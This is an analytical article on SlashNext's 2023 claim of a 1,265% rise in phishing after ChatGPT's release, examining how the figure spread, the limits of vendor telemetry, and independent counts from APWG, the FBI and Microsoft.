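# The claimed 1,265% rise in phishing after ChatGPT, and the evidence on AI-written phishing

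## What SlashNext claimed in 2023 and how the figure spread

The 1,265% figure is an estimate from SlashNext, a company in Pleasanton, California, that sold software for catching fraudulent messages. In a press release on 30 October 2023, the company reported that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265%, to 13.65 times the starting count, since the fourth quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (SlashNext, 2023). Patrick Harr, SlashNext's chief executive, said the timing was "not a coincidence".

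Journalists, consultants and academic researchers have repeated the number since then, often in a form that SlashNext never published.

### Phishing, and what a chatbot changes for the sender

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages or websites to get people to hand over passwords, money or access. In credential phishing, a message that seems to come from a bank or an IT department leads to a fake sign-in page, which sends the victim's login details to the attacker. In business email compromise (BEC), the sender poses as a colleague, an executive or a supplier and asks for money or data, for instance by telling a clerk to pay an invoice to a different account. These emails often have no link or attachment, in which case a filter that looks for bad links won't catch them. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation, and BEC emails are often spear phishing.

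ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, gave the public easy access to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. The obvious gain for someone writing a fraudulent email was fluency. Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* that experienced users had learned to spot fakes by their grammatical errors and poor design, and an LLM makes few grammatical errors. Recorded Future (2024), a threat-intelligence company, estimated that someone could produce about 1,000 phishing emails, nearly as convincing as human ones, for as little as $10 and in under two hours.

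Mass phishing was already easy before ChatGPT, so AI would not necessarily lead criminals to send more email. Saha Roy and colleagues describe phishing kits, ready-made tools that produce attacks with little or no manual work, and a sender can mail one text to any number of addresses. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in American Banker's *Fraudsters have a new use for generative AI*, argued that human scammers are limited by the slow work of talking each person who replies into paying, rather than by the number of replies. He said an LLM could take over those conversations, hundreds or thousands at a time. If he is right, AI could make fraud considerably worse without much change in the number of opening emails, which is what SlashNext counted.

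SlashNext had a commercial interest in the subject. Atif Mushtaq, who had helped design malware detection at the security firm FireEye, founded the company in 2017, according to ITPro's *Varonis snaps up AI email security specialist SlashNext*. Its product scanned email, web browsing and messaging apps such as Slack, Teams and WhatsApp. SlashNext advertised that the product used generative AI and detected threats with 99.9% accuracy. In the release that announced the 1,265% figure, Harr said customers trusted the company "to fight AI with AI", and the company invited readers to ask for a demonstration. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent count, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

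### The numbers in the report

The State of Phishing Report for 2023 drew on vendor telemetry, meaning the threats that a security company's products detect among its own customers, and on a poll of more than 300 cybersecurity professionals. For the telemetry, SlashNext's research group analysed what the company described as billions of threats in email, mobile and browser channels between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. The release lists the results from both sources together and distinguishes the survey results only by the word "polled".

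| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,265% | Rise in malicious phishing emails | Detections |
| 967% | Rise in credential phishing | Detections |
| 31,000 | Average number of phishing attacks per day | Detections |
| 68% | Share of phishing emails classed as text-based BEC | Detections |
| 39% | Share of attacks on mobile devices that came by SMS | Detections |
| 77% | Professionals who said they had been targets of phishing | Survey |
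| 46% | Professionals who said they had received a BEC attack | Survey |
| 28% | Professionals who said they had received phishing by text message | Survey |

The claims about growth are based entirely on the detections. The survey results describe what respondents had experienced but include no earlier year for comparison, so they cannot show a rise or a fall.

The release's opening paragraph describes the 1,265% as a rise in phishing "emails", but its list of key findings describes it as a rise in phishing "messages", which could include texts and chat messages. The scale is also unclear. An average of 31,000 attacks a day comes to about 11 million a year, so most of the "billions of threats" must have been something other than phishing attacks as the company counted them. The release does not give the starting count from which SlashNext calculated the percentage.

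SlashNext's researchers also studied criminals' activity on the dark web (the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software), particularly their use of chatbots. Harr relied on this research when he said that attackers were using tools like ChatGPT to help write BEC and other phishing messages. Such research can show that some criminals use LLMs, but it doesn't provide a count of emails.

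### Four quantities in one headline

A reader who sees "1,265%" next to "ChatGPT" is likely to take away that AI now writes most phishing, that the phishing works better, and that AI caused the increase. Those are separate claims, and each needs its own measurement:

- **Phishing volume** is how much phishing there is in a period, in some stated unit such as emails, websites or complaints.
- **AI share** is the fraction of malicious emails whose text an LLM wrote or reworded.
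- **Success rate** is how often a phishing email gets what its sender wanted, or some step towards it such as a click.
- **Attributable growth** is the part of a rise in phishing that would not have happened without generative AI.

The number of phishing emails, the share written by AI and the number that succeed can change independently. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 phishing emails a month both before and after ChatGPT's release. AI writes none of the earlier emails and half of the later ones, so the AI share rises from zero to 50% while the volume stays the same. If 10 emails a month succeeded before and 15 do now, successful attacks have risen by half, but a count of emails would not show the increase.

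The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because phishing volume can multiply without any LLM involved. Criminals may rent more sending capacity, or a security company may sign up more customers and so see more email.

SlashNext gave a figure for only one of the four quantities, volume. Harr inferred attributable growth from the timing and the dark-web research. The release gave no figure for AI share, and American Banker was unusual among the early reports in saying so. It said it was unclear how many of the emails people had written by hand, how many came from legitimate models such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and how many came from chatbots built for crime.

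### How the claim changed in retelling

The first reports differed mainly in how strongly their headlines attributed the rise to ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext report uncovers 1,265% increase in phishing emails in a year* (2023), published on the day of the release, gave no cause in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Links ChatGPT to 1265% Rise in Phishing Emails* suggested a connection, and Security Boulevard's *SlashNext: ChatGPT Led to a 1,265% Jump in Phishing Attacks* made the strongest causal claim. The New Jersey business association NJBIA likewise told its members that programs such as ChatGPT "have led to" a sharp increase.

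SlashNext is partly responsible for the causal claim, which it made before anyone else did. Its researchers wrote in the full report, as quoted by Security Boulevard, that chatbots "contributed to the increase". That wording leaves more room for other causes than "led to" does.

Some coverage also misreported or obscured the source of the number. BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch* wrongly presented the 1,265% as a finding of the survey of 300 professionals. TechRadar left the source unclear by describing the report as based on the firm's expertise and the survey before giving the growth figures. A reader of either article would reasonably think the figure came from a few hundred people estimating how much phishing they had seen. Infosecurity Magazine made a smaller error with a survey result, reporting that 28% of attacks arrived by text message when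 the survey had found that 28% of respondents had received phishing by text message.

None of these early stories included a second count of phishing. BetaNews, Security Boulevard and Infosecurity Magazine all quoted the same outside commentator, Mika Aalto, chief executive of Hoxhunt, which sells anti-phishing training. In the quoted remarks, he spoke about AI making phishing more convincing and easier to produce, but did not say that Hoxhunt had seen anything like a thirteenfold rise.

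The most garbled version passed through Stocklytics, a financial-analysis website. Daily Host News' *Email security firms see over 10X surge in email phishing attacks* relied on a Stocklytics analysis and reported that criminals sent about 31,000 fraudulent emails a day "during the last quarter of 2022". In its release, SlashNext gave 31,000 as the daily average over the study and did not tie it to that quarter. The Australian site nestegg printed the same misdated number. The error matters because the 1,265% rise is measured from the last quarter of 2022. A starting level of 31,000 a day would imply about 423,000 a day by the autumn of 2023, a number SlashNext never reported. Daily Host News also rounded the 68% up to 70% and wrote that "certain companies" had seen surges of "up to" 1,265%, which turned one vendor's overall figure into the top of a range across several firms.

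Academic papers quickly picked up the claim. A revised version of the paper by Saha Roy and colleagues cites two news stories about it in the first paragraph, one from CNBC and one from Infosecurity Magazine. It uses them only to support the general point that malicious actors want to exploit LLMs, which is a fair use. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (Mishra and Varshney, 2025) describes a 1,265% surge in "GenAI driven phishing incidents over the past year". That wording moves the period forward by well over a year. It also attributes the whole increase to AI, although SlashNext had counted all the phishing email it detected, whether or not AI wrote it.

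Some other professional writers were more careful. Recorded Future wrote in July 2024 that researchers had "associated" a "reported" increase with the release of tools such as ChatGPT, and both words are accurate. But later that year, *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey on the market for security products, stated that phishing attacks in general "have risen by 1,265 percent" since generative AI platforms began to proliferate in 2022. The sentence does not mention SlashNext or say that the count came from one company's products.

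McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook*, a companion piece promoting the same article, includes a chart of phishing websites. Their number rose from about 2 million in 2022 to nearly 5 million in 2023, an increase of 138% "since ChatGPT launched". The 1,265% figure counts emails, so both figures could be correct. But a reader who took each as a measure of phishing overall would get estimates of its growth that differ by a factor of nine.

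The claim also reached the World Economic Forum, which has a large audience among policymakers. A Forum video titled *Phishing attacks are up 1,200%. AI is both the cause and solution* refers to the organisation's cybersecurity outlook for 2025. The accompanying text gives no source for the 1,200%, which is probably SlashNext's figure rounded down. By this stage, the claim was that AI had caused the rise.

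### Later figures and the sale of the company

In May 2024, SlashNext's *Alarming spike in phishing, BEC and other message-based attacks* reported a 4,151% rise in malicious phishing messages since the launch of ChatGPT and a 341% rise in the previous six months. It described the increase as "fueled by AI-generated attacks". SiliconANGLE (2024), whose headline the year before had not mentioned AI, reported that AI services such as ChatGPT were driving much of the growth. SlashNext published another report on the second half of 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Attacks Double in 2024* relayed its main results, a 202% rise in phishing messages and a 703% rise in credential phishing. The headline understates the rise in phishing messages, since a 202% increase means they roughly tripled.

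On 2 September 2025 the data-security company Varonis (2025) announced that it had acquired SlashNext and would build the email product into its own platform. CyberScoop's *Varonis buys AI email security firm SlashNext* reported a price of up to $150 million.

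## How security companies produce such percentages, and where they fail

SlashNext's figures, like most of the large percentages that security companies publish about phishing, come from vendor telemetry. The company's software scans customers' incoming messages and flags some as malicious. The company sorts these into categories such as credential phishing and BEC, then compares the count with that of an earlier period. The count can rise because criminals send more phishing or because of changes at the company.

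### From scanned messages to a percentage

Suppose a company protects M mailboxes, r phishing emails arrive at each mailbox in a quarter, and the software catches and correctly labels a fraction d of them. Leaving aside harmless emails that the software flags by mistake, the company will count M × r × d phishing emails. The growth it reports is therefore a product:

growth in the count = growth in mailboxes × growth in phishing per mailbox × growth in the fraction caught

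The number of phishing emails a security company detects depends on how many mailboxes it protects, how much phishing each mailbox receives, and what fraction of it the software catches. Only the second factor measures a rise in phishing per mailbox. In an invented example, the number of mailboxes a company protects grows 2.2-fold over a year, and the fraction of phishing its software catches doubles. If phishing per mailbox rises 3.1-fold, the company's count rises about 13.65-fold, and it can truthfully announce an increase of about 1,265%. A 3.1-fold rise would still be serious, but it is less than a quarter of the published multiple.

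The customer growth in this example is realistic for the industry. Perception Point (2024), another email-security firm, announced that its customer base grew by 120% in 2023, a 2.2-fold increase. SlashNext (2022) launched its email service for Microsoft 365 in March 2022, about seven months before the quarter it later used as the baseline for the 1,265% figure. A new service can add customers very quickly, but SlashNext's announcement of the figure gives no customer numbers for either period.

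SlashNext's software also changed during the year the company measured. An AI tool for detecting phishing launched on 28 February 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *SlashNext debuts generative AI tool for detecting phishing emails* (2023). CRN's *SlashNext Unveils Its Own Generative AI To Thwart ChatGPT-Powered Email Attacks* explains that SlashNext's LLM wrote thousands of variations on BEC emails the company had already caught, and the filter used them to help decide which incoming emails to block. Customers on the enterprise plan could use the tool from March, so it was on the market in the last quarter measured but not in the first, October to December 2022. It was meant to catch text-based BEC, which made up 68% of the phishing emails in the 2023 report. The published numbers don't show how much of the increase came from better detection. Trend Micro, a larger competitor, acknowledges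 this problem in its own data in its *Email Threat Landscape Report*, which says a 27% yearly increase in detections "may reflect stronger defenses".

How a company classifies messages also affects its phishing count. If it moves a type of message from "spam" to "BEC", the count goes up even though its customers receive the same email.

Finally, the percentage depends on which periods the company compares, because phishing can swing widely within months. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) shows that the weekly number of QR-code phishing emails rose from around 1 million at the start of January 2026 to around 6 million in early April, then fell back towards 1 million by the end of June. Comparing the start of January with early April gives a rise of about 500%, while comparing it with the end of June gives almost no change. When the starting count is small, a few extra emails can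 add hundreds of percentage points.

### What SlashNext disclosed

SlashNext's 2023 release describes its method in one clause. Apart from the channels and the dates, it specifies only that the billions of threats included "link-based, malicious attachments and natural language messages". It omits the starting count, the number of messages scanned, the growth in customers, and whether SlashNext adjusted the percentage for that growth or for changes in its software.

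In November 2023, the industry analyst Osterman Research pointed out in *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* that SlashNext had not disclosed how many emails it analysed each day. Osterman calculated that if SlashNext saw 1% of the roughly 350 billion emails sent worldwide each day, the 31,000 daily attacks it reported would amount to about one in 113,000 emails.

The true number of emails could be far smaller. Cloudflare's *2023 Phishing Threats Report* does state that the company processed about 13 billion messages between May 2022 and May 2023, and its sample included 250 million malicious ones, or roughly 2%. If SlashNext's customers had received attacks at that rate, 31,000 a day would have come from only 1.6 million emails a day, less than a two-thousandth of the traffic in Osterman's example. With a pool that small, one or two large new customers could have noticeably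 changed the count, and therefore the reported rise.

### Working the 2023 numbers

SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day over the year and a rise of 1,265%, or 13.65-fold. If phishing rose by the same amount each quarter, these figures imply roughly 4,200 attacks a day in the last quarter of 2022, then 22,000, 40,000 and finally 58,000 in the third quarter of 2023. This is only an illustration, since SlashNext did not publish quarterly counts and the growth may have been uneven.

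The percentage depends heavily on the number of attacks in the first quarter. If that quarter was unusually quiet and a typical one had twice as many attacks, the same final count would be a rise of about 580% over a typical quarter.

SlashNext's 2022 report makes the unit in its 2023 report hard to interpret. The 2022 report counted more than 255 million attacks in six months, a 61% increase in the rate of phishing compared with 2021. That is about 1.4 million attacks a day, or 45 times the 31,000 a day in the 2023 report. The 2023 report claimed a rise in phishing, not the 98% fall these figures would imply, so the two reports must have counted different things. VentureBeat's *Phishing attacks jump 61% in 2022, with 255M attacks detected* describes the 2022 data as a sample of threats that SlashNext products had detected in email, mobile and browser channels. MSSP Alert's *SlashNext Launches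 AI-Powered Cloud Email Security Solution* gives a third figure, 700,000 new threats analysed by the company each day. The 61% and 1,265% increases therefore can't be compared to show that growth in phishing accelerated twentyfold after ChatGPT.

The mix of attacks also changed in a way that the growth figures don't explain. In SlashNext's 2022 report, 76% of threats were attempts to steal login details. In its 2023 report, 68% of phishing emails were text-based BEC, which leaves at most 32% for credential phishing. Yet SlashNext also reported that credential phishing had risen by 967%, compared with 1,265% for phishing as a whole. If credential phishing had made up 76% of the total in the starting quarter, growth at those two rates would have left it at 59% in the last quarter. Part of the discrepancy may come from the 2022 figure covering all channels and the 2023 figure covering only email.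 SlashNext may also have changed how it classified attacks, which would have affected the growth figures too.

### The 2024 updates

SlashNext published two more sets of figures in 2024, which can be used to check the first. The table shows each percentage rise as a multiple of its starting count, so that the multiples for successive periods can be multiplied together.

| Published | Reported rise | Period, as SlashNext described it | Multiple |
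|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,265% | Since the fourth quarter of 2022 | 13.65 |
| May 2024 | 856% | "The prior 12 months" | 9.56 |
| May 2024 | 341% | The last six months | 4.41 |
| May 2024 | 4,151% | Since the launch of ChatGPT | 42.51 |
| December 2024 | 202% | Since the mid-year report, per 1,000 mailboxes | 3.02 |

SlashNext announced a 4,151% increase between ChatGPT's launch and May 2024, which means the count reached 42.51 times its starting level. If it rose 4.41-fold in the last six months, it must have risen 9.64-fold before that, an increase of 864%. But the October 2023 report put the increase over roughly the same period at 1,265%. Combined with the later 4.41-fold rise, that would make the total increase about 5,900%, well above the announced figure.

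The May 2024 release contains a likely explanation. SlashNext (2024) wrote that the 341% came "on top of" an 856% increase over the prior twelve months, which is very close to the 864% that the other two figures imply. SlashNext seems to have recalculated the first year or counted a wider set of messages, since the 856% covers "email and messaging threats" while the 1,265% covers phishing emails. The release does not mention the difference. SlashNext still cited 1,265% as the increase since ChatGPT's launch in a product announcement of 1 May 2024, three weeks before replacing it with 4,151%.

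The periods are also ambiguous. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI services have driven a huge surge in phishing attacks* (2024) reports 856% as the rise over the last twelve months, which would include the six months of the 341% rise. But 856% is so close to 864% that the twelve months more likely came before those six.

The figures for particular types of attack in the same release are harder to reconcile with the total. SlashNext reported that over the last six months BEC had risen by 29% and credential phishing by 217%, both well below the 341% for all threats. If there were 100 threats at the start, with 68 of them BEC, as in the 2023 report, and the rest credential phishing, growth at the reported rates would produce 88 BEC attacks and 101 credential attacks, or 189 in total. A 341% rise would produce 441, which is 252 more. QR codes, which the company said were in 11% of malicious emails,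 could account for about 49 of the difference. The rest would have to come from types of threat for which the release has no growth figure, such as malicious attachments and messages outside email. Part of the 341% is a change in coverage if SlashNext began counting some of these during the period. Otherwise, the release omitted growth figures for the threats that made up most of the increase.

SlashNext's last report before the sale used a better measure. According to passages reproduced in KnowBe4's *Credential Phishing Increased by 703% in H2 2024*, the 202% was a rise in phishing messages per 1,000 mailboxes. Dividing by mailboxes removes the effect of customer growth, but not the effect of better detection or of new customers who attract more attacks than the old ones. SlashNext also gave two rates for the attacks it caught that differ by a factor of four, "close to one advanced attack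 per mailbox each week" and, in the next sentence, nearly one per mailbox each month.

The 202% and 4,151% increases cannot simply be multiplied, because only the first is measured per mailbox. Multiplying them would give a 128-fold increase in phishing over two years.

### Darktrace's 135% and Huntress's 1,380%

Darktrace, a British security company, published an influential figure months before SlashNext did. Its blog post *Cyber Security Threats* (Heinemeyer, 2023) reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" among thousands of its email customers from January to February 2023, "corresponding with the widespread adoption of ChatGPT". Darktrace calls a phishing email novel if its meaning and sentence structure differ strongly from those of other phishing emails. Such an email might be written by an LLM or by a person with a new idea for a scam.

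Darktrace compared one month with the next, so the 135% doesn't show whether the rise was a lasting trend or limited to February. In a footnote to a press release, the company says it used the average change across its customers' deployments, "with control of outliers". If it averaged each customer's percentage change, customers with small counts can dominate the result. For example, if one customer's count rises from 1 to 5 and another's falls from 100 to 90, the average change is a rise of 195%, although the total falls from 101 to 95. Controlling for outliers would reduce this problem, but Darktrace doesn't explain in the footnote how it did so.

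In the same blog post, Heinemeyer wrote that the number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had "remained steady since ChatGPT's release", a finding that received much less attention. Attacks that relied on malicious links had declined, while the emails had become longer and more complex. On the straight-line illustration above, SlashNext's count would already have risen fivefold by the first quarter of 2023. The two companies may both have reported correctly what they saw among their own customers, but then neither number measures phishing in general. Darktrace later reported a further 35% rise in novel attacks between September and December 2023, but Techzine noted that the connection with LLMs could not be confirmed.

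In June 2026, Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reported a figure much like SlashNext's, a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing. In this technique, the attacker persuades a victim to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account without a stolen password. The figure covers only this technique, and only among organisations that Huntress protects.

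Huntress compared six months (July to December 2025) with four (January to April 2026). If it compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, and if it compared monthly rates, the rise was 14.8-fold. Its public summary doesn't include the counts or specify the method. The later period also included a burst of activity that did not last. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) describes a first wave early in the year, which ran through the hosting platform Railway and later tapered off. A second wave, through a server reseller called BL Networks, began in April. Huntress linked 533 events to one of the reseller's addresses in the second half of that month, including 113 successful logins within 48 hours. By July the activity was decreasing, with 26 critical incidents between the 3rd and the 27th.

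Huntress attributed the Railway wave to EvilTokens, a subscription service that sells phishing tools to other criminals. It also argued that AI was involved, because no two messages were identical across 344 victim organisations in one wave. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) says this suggests that the attackers used generative AI to personalise messages. That is a reasonable inference about how the attackers wrote the messages, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of a convenient new kit and cheap hosting.

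Several outlets nonetheless attributed the increase to AI. The headline of IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) omits the technique, device code phishing. Expert Insights' *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing* (2026) names the technique but says that AI-generated messages and disposable cloud infrastructure "drove" the jump. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026), relaying a TechRadar story, wrongly treats the figure as the growth of one criminal service and attributes it largely to AI. Outlets had treated the 1,265% figure in much the same way less than three years earlier.

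### The case for vendor data

There is good evidence that the surge Huntress detected was real. Microsoft described a large device-code campaign that used AI and automation throughout, and linked it to the emergence of EvilTokens. It also noted that earlier attacks of this kind were typically narrow in scope, which helps explain the high percentage. Push Security found that web pages for device-code phishing had increased about 37.5-fold by early 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026). The multiples differ because Push Security counted pages, while Huntress counted attacks on its customers. All three companies saw the same technique spread, but a general count of phishing could have missed it because a rare technique can multiply many times without changing the total much.

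Vendors also detect phishing that public counts miss. A BEC email with no link has no phishing website to count, and counts based on user reports omit emails that nobody reports. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that collects such reports, found that some major email providers were blocking messages in which users forwarded suspected phishing to it (APWG, 2024). A company that scans its customers' mail doesn't depend on users forwarding it. SlashNext may well have caught 13.65 times as many phishing emails in one quarter as a year earlier, especially if it started from a few thousand a day.

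Harr defended the figure in the original release, saying the aim was "not to overstate or exaggerate" the threat from generative AI. SlashNext later used the number to sell products, as vendors commonly do with their research, so it had little reason to publish customer growth that would shrink its headline figure. Darktrace had the same incentive but still published its inconvenient finding that attack numbers had held steady. The more specific weakness of the 1,265% figure is that SlashNext did not release the few numbers an outsider would need to work out how much of the rise came from attackers, above all the mailboxes protected and the phishing emails caught in each quarter.

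## Whether phishing grew, and whether AI was the cause

Independent counts show nothing like a thirteenfold rise in phishing after ChatGPT's release. The best-known count fell by about a quarter over the period in which SlashNext reported its 1,265% increase. But it counts websites rather than emails, so it can't show how many phishing emails SlashNext's customers received.

### Phishing websites

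The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counts phishing websites, using emails that its members and the public forward to it and web addresses that members submit. A phisher may advertise one site through thousands of customised links, so APWG groups links that share a base and counts them as one site. It calls these sites "attacks", which can make them sound like emails.

APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* (2022) counted 1,350,037 phishing sites in October to December 2022, the quarter SlashNext used as its baseline. By the third quarter of 2023, the last one SlashNext measured, the count had fallen 26% to 999,956, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024). The count reached a record 1,624,144 in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, but fell 38% over the next two quarters while ChatGPT remained available.

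The annual totals don't show a surge either. APWG counted 4,744,699 phishing sites in 2022 and 4,987,809 in 2023, a rise of 5%. The total then fell to 3.76 million in 2024 and was 3.8 million in 2025, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026). APWG counted 1,069,681 sites in the second quarter of 2026, 21% fewer than in the quarter SlashNext used as its baseline, although June 2026 had the highest monthly count since April 2023, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

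Phishing grew fastest before ChatGPT's release. APWG's quarterly phishing count rose 5.5-fold between early 2020 and the third quarter of 2022. APWG attributed the rise in that last quarter partly to attacks on several specific brands.

APWG also counts the different subject lines in the phishing emails it receives, as a rough measure of their variety. The monthly counts add up to about 253,000 for the last quarter of 2022 and 68,000 for the last quarter of 2023. The number would probably have risen if LLMs had led phishers to send many more emails with varied wording.

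### What a count of websites misses

A large rise in text-based BEC, which dominated SlashNext's detections, could leave APWG's figures unchanged because those emails often have no link.

Many phishing emails can also link to the same site. Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 7,100 for every site APWG counted in that quarter. So the number of emails could rise while the number of sites fell.

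This explanation is less convincing for credential phishing, which usually needs a fake sign-in page. If SlashNext's 967% rise in credential phishing had happened across the internet while the number of sites fell by 26%, each site would have had to serve about 14 times as many emails. Some phishers avoid using a website by attaching a file that opens a fake sign-in page on the victim's own device, but this method would have to have become far more common to account for the difference.

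APWG also counts only the phishing that people report, and mail systems block some of those reports. APWG mentioned this problem when its count of email campaigns fell by 45% in late 2025, but its report on 2023 doesn't list blocked reports as a reason for that year's fall in phishing sites.

Finally, a count of websites captures little phishing by phone. OpSec Security, an APWG member, recorded nearly 260% more voice phishing in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier. APWG's figures are therefore evidence against a thirteenfold rise in phishing across the internet, but they don't rule out a rise that large among SlashNext's customers.

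### Complaints to the FBI and Microsoft's email counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counts crimes that the public reports to it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compares three years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
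| BEC complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| BEC losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |

Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025. The comparison begins after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether phishing changed when the chatbot appeared. Complaints also undercount phishing, because most people who receive a phishing email don't report it to the FBI, and a company that loses money to one may tell only its bank.

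Reported phishing losses rose 11.5-fold while complaints fell, which could mean that phishing became more damaging even as it became less common. But complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, or from 1% of the total to 25%. Such an abrupt change probably owes more to how people filed complaints, or how the FBI recorded them, than to a change in criminals' targets. The FBI's 2023 and 2025 figures for phishing losses and complaints may therefore not be comparable.

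Microsoft counts phishing emails directly. It detected about 8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, a fall of 8%. The second-quarter figure is about 84 million a day, or about 2,700 times the daily average that SlashNext reported in 2023. These counts are also vendor telemetry, and they start more than three years too late to test the 1,265% claim.

Phishing counts depend heavily on the company making them. Microsoft detected about 16 million BEC emails in the second quarter, which was 0.2% of its phishing total, compared with 68% for SlashNext. The years differ, but a gap that large suggests the two companies were catching or classifying very different emails. More than half of Microsoft's BEC emails came in April, when the count rose by 121% before falling by 62% in May. Microsoft attributed the spike to a few large campaigns.

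### McKinsey's 138% rise

McKinsey's claim that phishing sites rose 138% after ChatGPT's launch conflicts with APWG's count. The 2023 value in McKinsey's chart matches APWG's total, but the chart's 2022 value, about 2 million, is less than half of APWG's.

The chart cannot come from Proofpoint's *2023 State of the Phish* (2023), the source McKinsey credits. That report draws on surveys, simulated phishing tests and user-reported emails. Proofpoint released it on 28 February 2023, ten months before anyone could have counted that year's phishing sites.

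The 2022 value may come from an older Google series. Google detected 2.11 million phishing sites in 2020, according to TechRadar's *2020 was a record year for phishing sites* (2021), and stopped updating its chart of unsafe websites in February 2021. An increase from 2.11 million to APWG's 2023 total would be 136%, close to McKinsey's 138%. If the 138% does combine the two series, it compares Google's 2020 count, from before ChatGPT, with APWG's 2023 count. APWG's own figures rose 5% from 2022 to 2023.

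### SlashNext's case for AI as the cause

SlashNext's argument, put together from its report and Patrick Harr's statements, runs as follows:

1. Phishing rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT.
2. Criminals discussed ChatGPT online and sold tools such as WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malicious text.
3. Most of the phishing that SlashNext detected was text-based, and LLMs write such text well.
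4. Therefore, generative AI contributed to the rise.

The timing is consistent with ChatGPT causing the rise, but also with anything else that changed in 2023, including SlashNext's own detection software. Phishing sites had multiplied more than fivefold in under three years without ChatGPT, so a steep rise can happen without an LLM. About a third of the baseline quarter also fell after ChatGPT's release, so the figure doesn't cleanly compare phishing before and after it.

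That quarter may also have been unusually quiet for some kinds of BEC. Fortra, a security company that supplies BEC data to APWG, saw 64% fewer BEC attacks requesting wire transfers than in the previous quarter. A return to the earlier level would have been a 2.8-fold rise. But wire transfers made up only about 1% of the BEC attacks Fortra saw, so this would have had little effect on a count of all BEC.

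Posts on criminal forums are good evidence of interest in LLMs, but neither a post nor a chatbot subscription shows how many emails someone sent, or whether they would have sent them without an LLM. SlashNext also acknowledges in its report that most criminal chatbots were wrappers, programs that pass a user's requests on to ChatGPT. The variety of products on sale therefore made criminals' new capabilities look broader than they were, though criminals could still get help from ChatGPT itself.

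The large share of text-based phishing is weaker evidence of AI's role than it seems, because the shift towards it began before ChatGPT. PhishLabs, a Fortra brand that analyses emails reported by corporate users, found that the share of emails seeking a reply rose in every quarter of 2022, while the share of credential theft fell. Many of these emails also need little writing. In Microsoft's 2026 data, 87–92% of the first emails in business email compromise attacks were generic messages such as "Are you at your desk?" An LLM may help more with the later conversation, as Bruce Schneier argued, but SlashNext didn't count those later messages.

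SlashNext did not report testing any of the emails for AI authorship. In its report, it attributed credential phishing to demand from ransomware groups, a cause unrelated to AI. These groups can use stolen login details to get into a company's network.

In remarks quoted by Security Boulevard, Harr acknowledged "some debate about the true influence of generative AI" but said SlashNext's research had shown criminals using tools like ChatGPT. He added that phishing had risen by more than 1,000% in the same period. "We cannot ignore statistics like this," he said in the SlashNext press release.

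This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI contributed something, since criminals were using LLMs and it would be surprising if that had produced no additional phishing. But AI would have "contributed" whether it caused 1% of the rise or 90%. Osterman Research summarised SlashNext's finding as AI being "a significant contributing factor", and the argument gives no reason to call the contribution significant.

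### Other things that change the amount of phishing

The number of phishing sites fell in 2023, probably in part because Freenom stopped giving away web addresses that January. The company had offered free addresses ending in .tk, .ml and three other suffixes, and phishers used up their remaining ones by the middle of the year. APWG reported that 14% of all phishing attacks in past years had used Freenom addresses.

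Freenom's exit could have hidden some growth in phishing sites elsewhere, but not a large increase. If 14% of the sites in the last quarter of 2022 used Freenom addresses, and all of them disappeared and were not replaced, that would explain about 189,000 of the 350,000 fewer sites in SlashNext's final quarter. The number of other sites would still have fallen by 14%.

Phishing kits sold by subscription can increase the volume of phishing. According to Proofpoint, some sellers were already offering kits in 2022 that could get past multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone). The clearest evidence that kits matter comes from Tycoon2FA, a service that Microsoft disrupted in March 2026. Phishing emails linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million by June 2026.

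The disruption also coincided with a steep decline in one of Tycoon2FA's main techniques. Some phishing pages hide the fake sign-in page from security scanners by making visitors pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. Microsoft detected nearly 12 million attacks of this kind in March and 2.2 million in June. Tycoon2FA had been behind 76% of these pages at its peak in December 2025. LLMs were just as available in June as in March, so access to AI can't explain the fall. Even so, Tycoon2FA's 15.1 million emails a month were less than 1% of all the phishing Microsoft detected.

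A single gang can have a similar effect on BEC. APWG reported that wire-transfer BEC attacks rose by 136% in the last quarter of 2025. Fortra attributed the rise to a group called Scripted Sparrow, which it estimated sent up to 6 million targeted emails a month.

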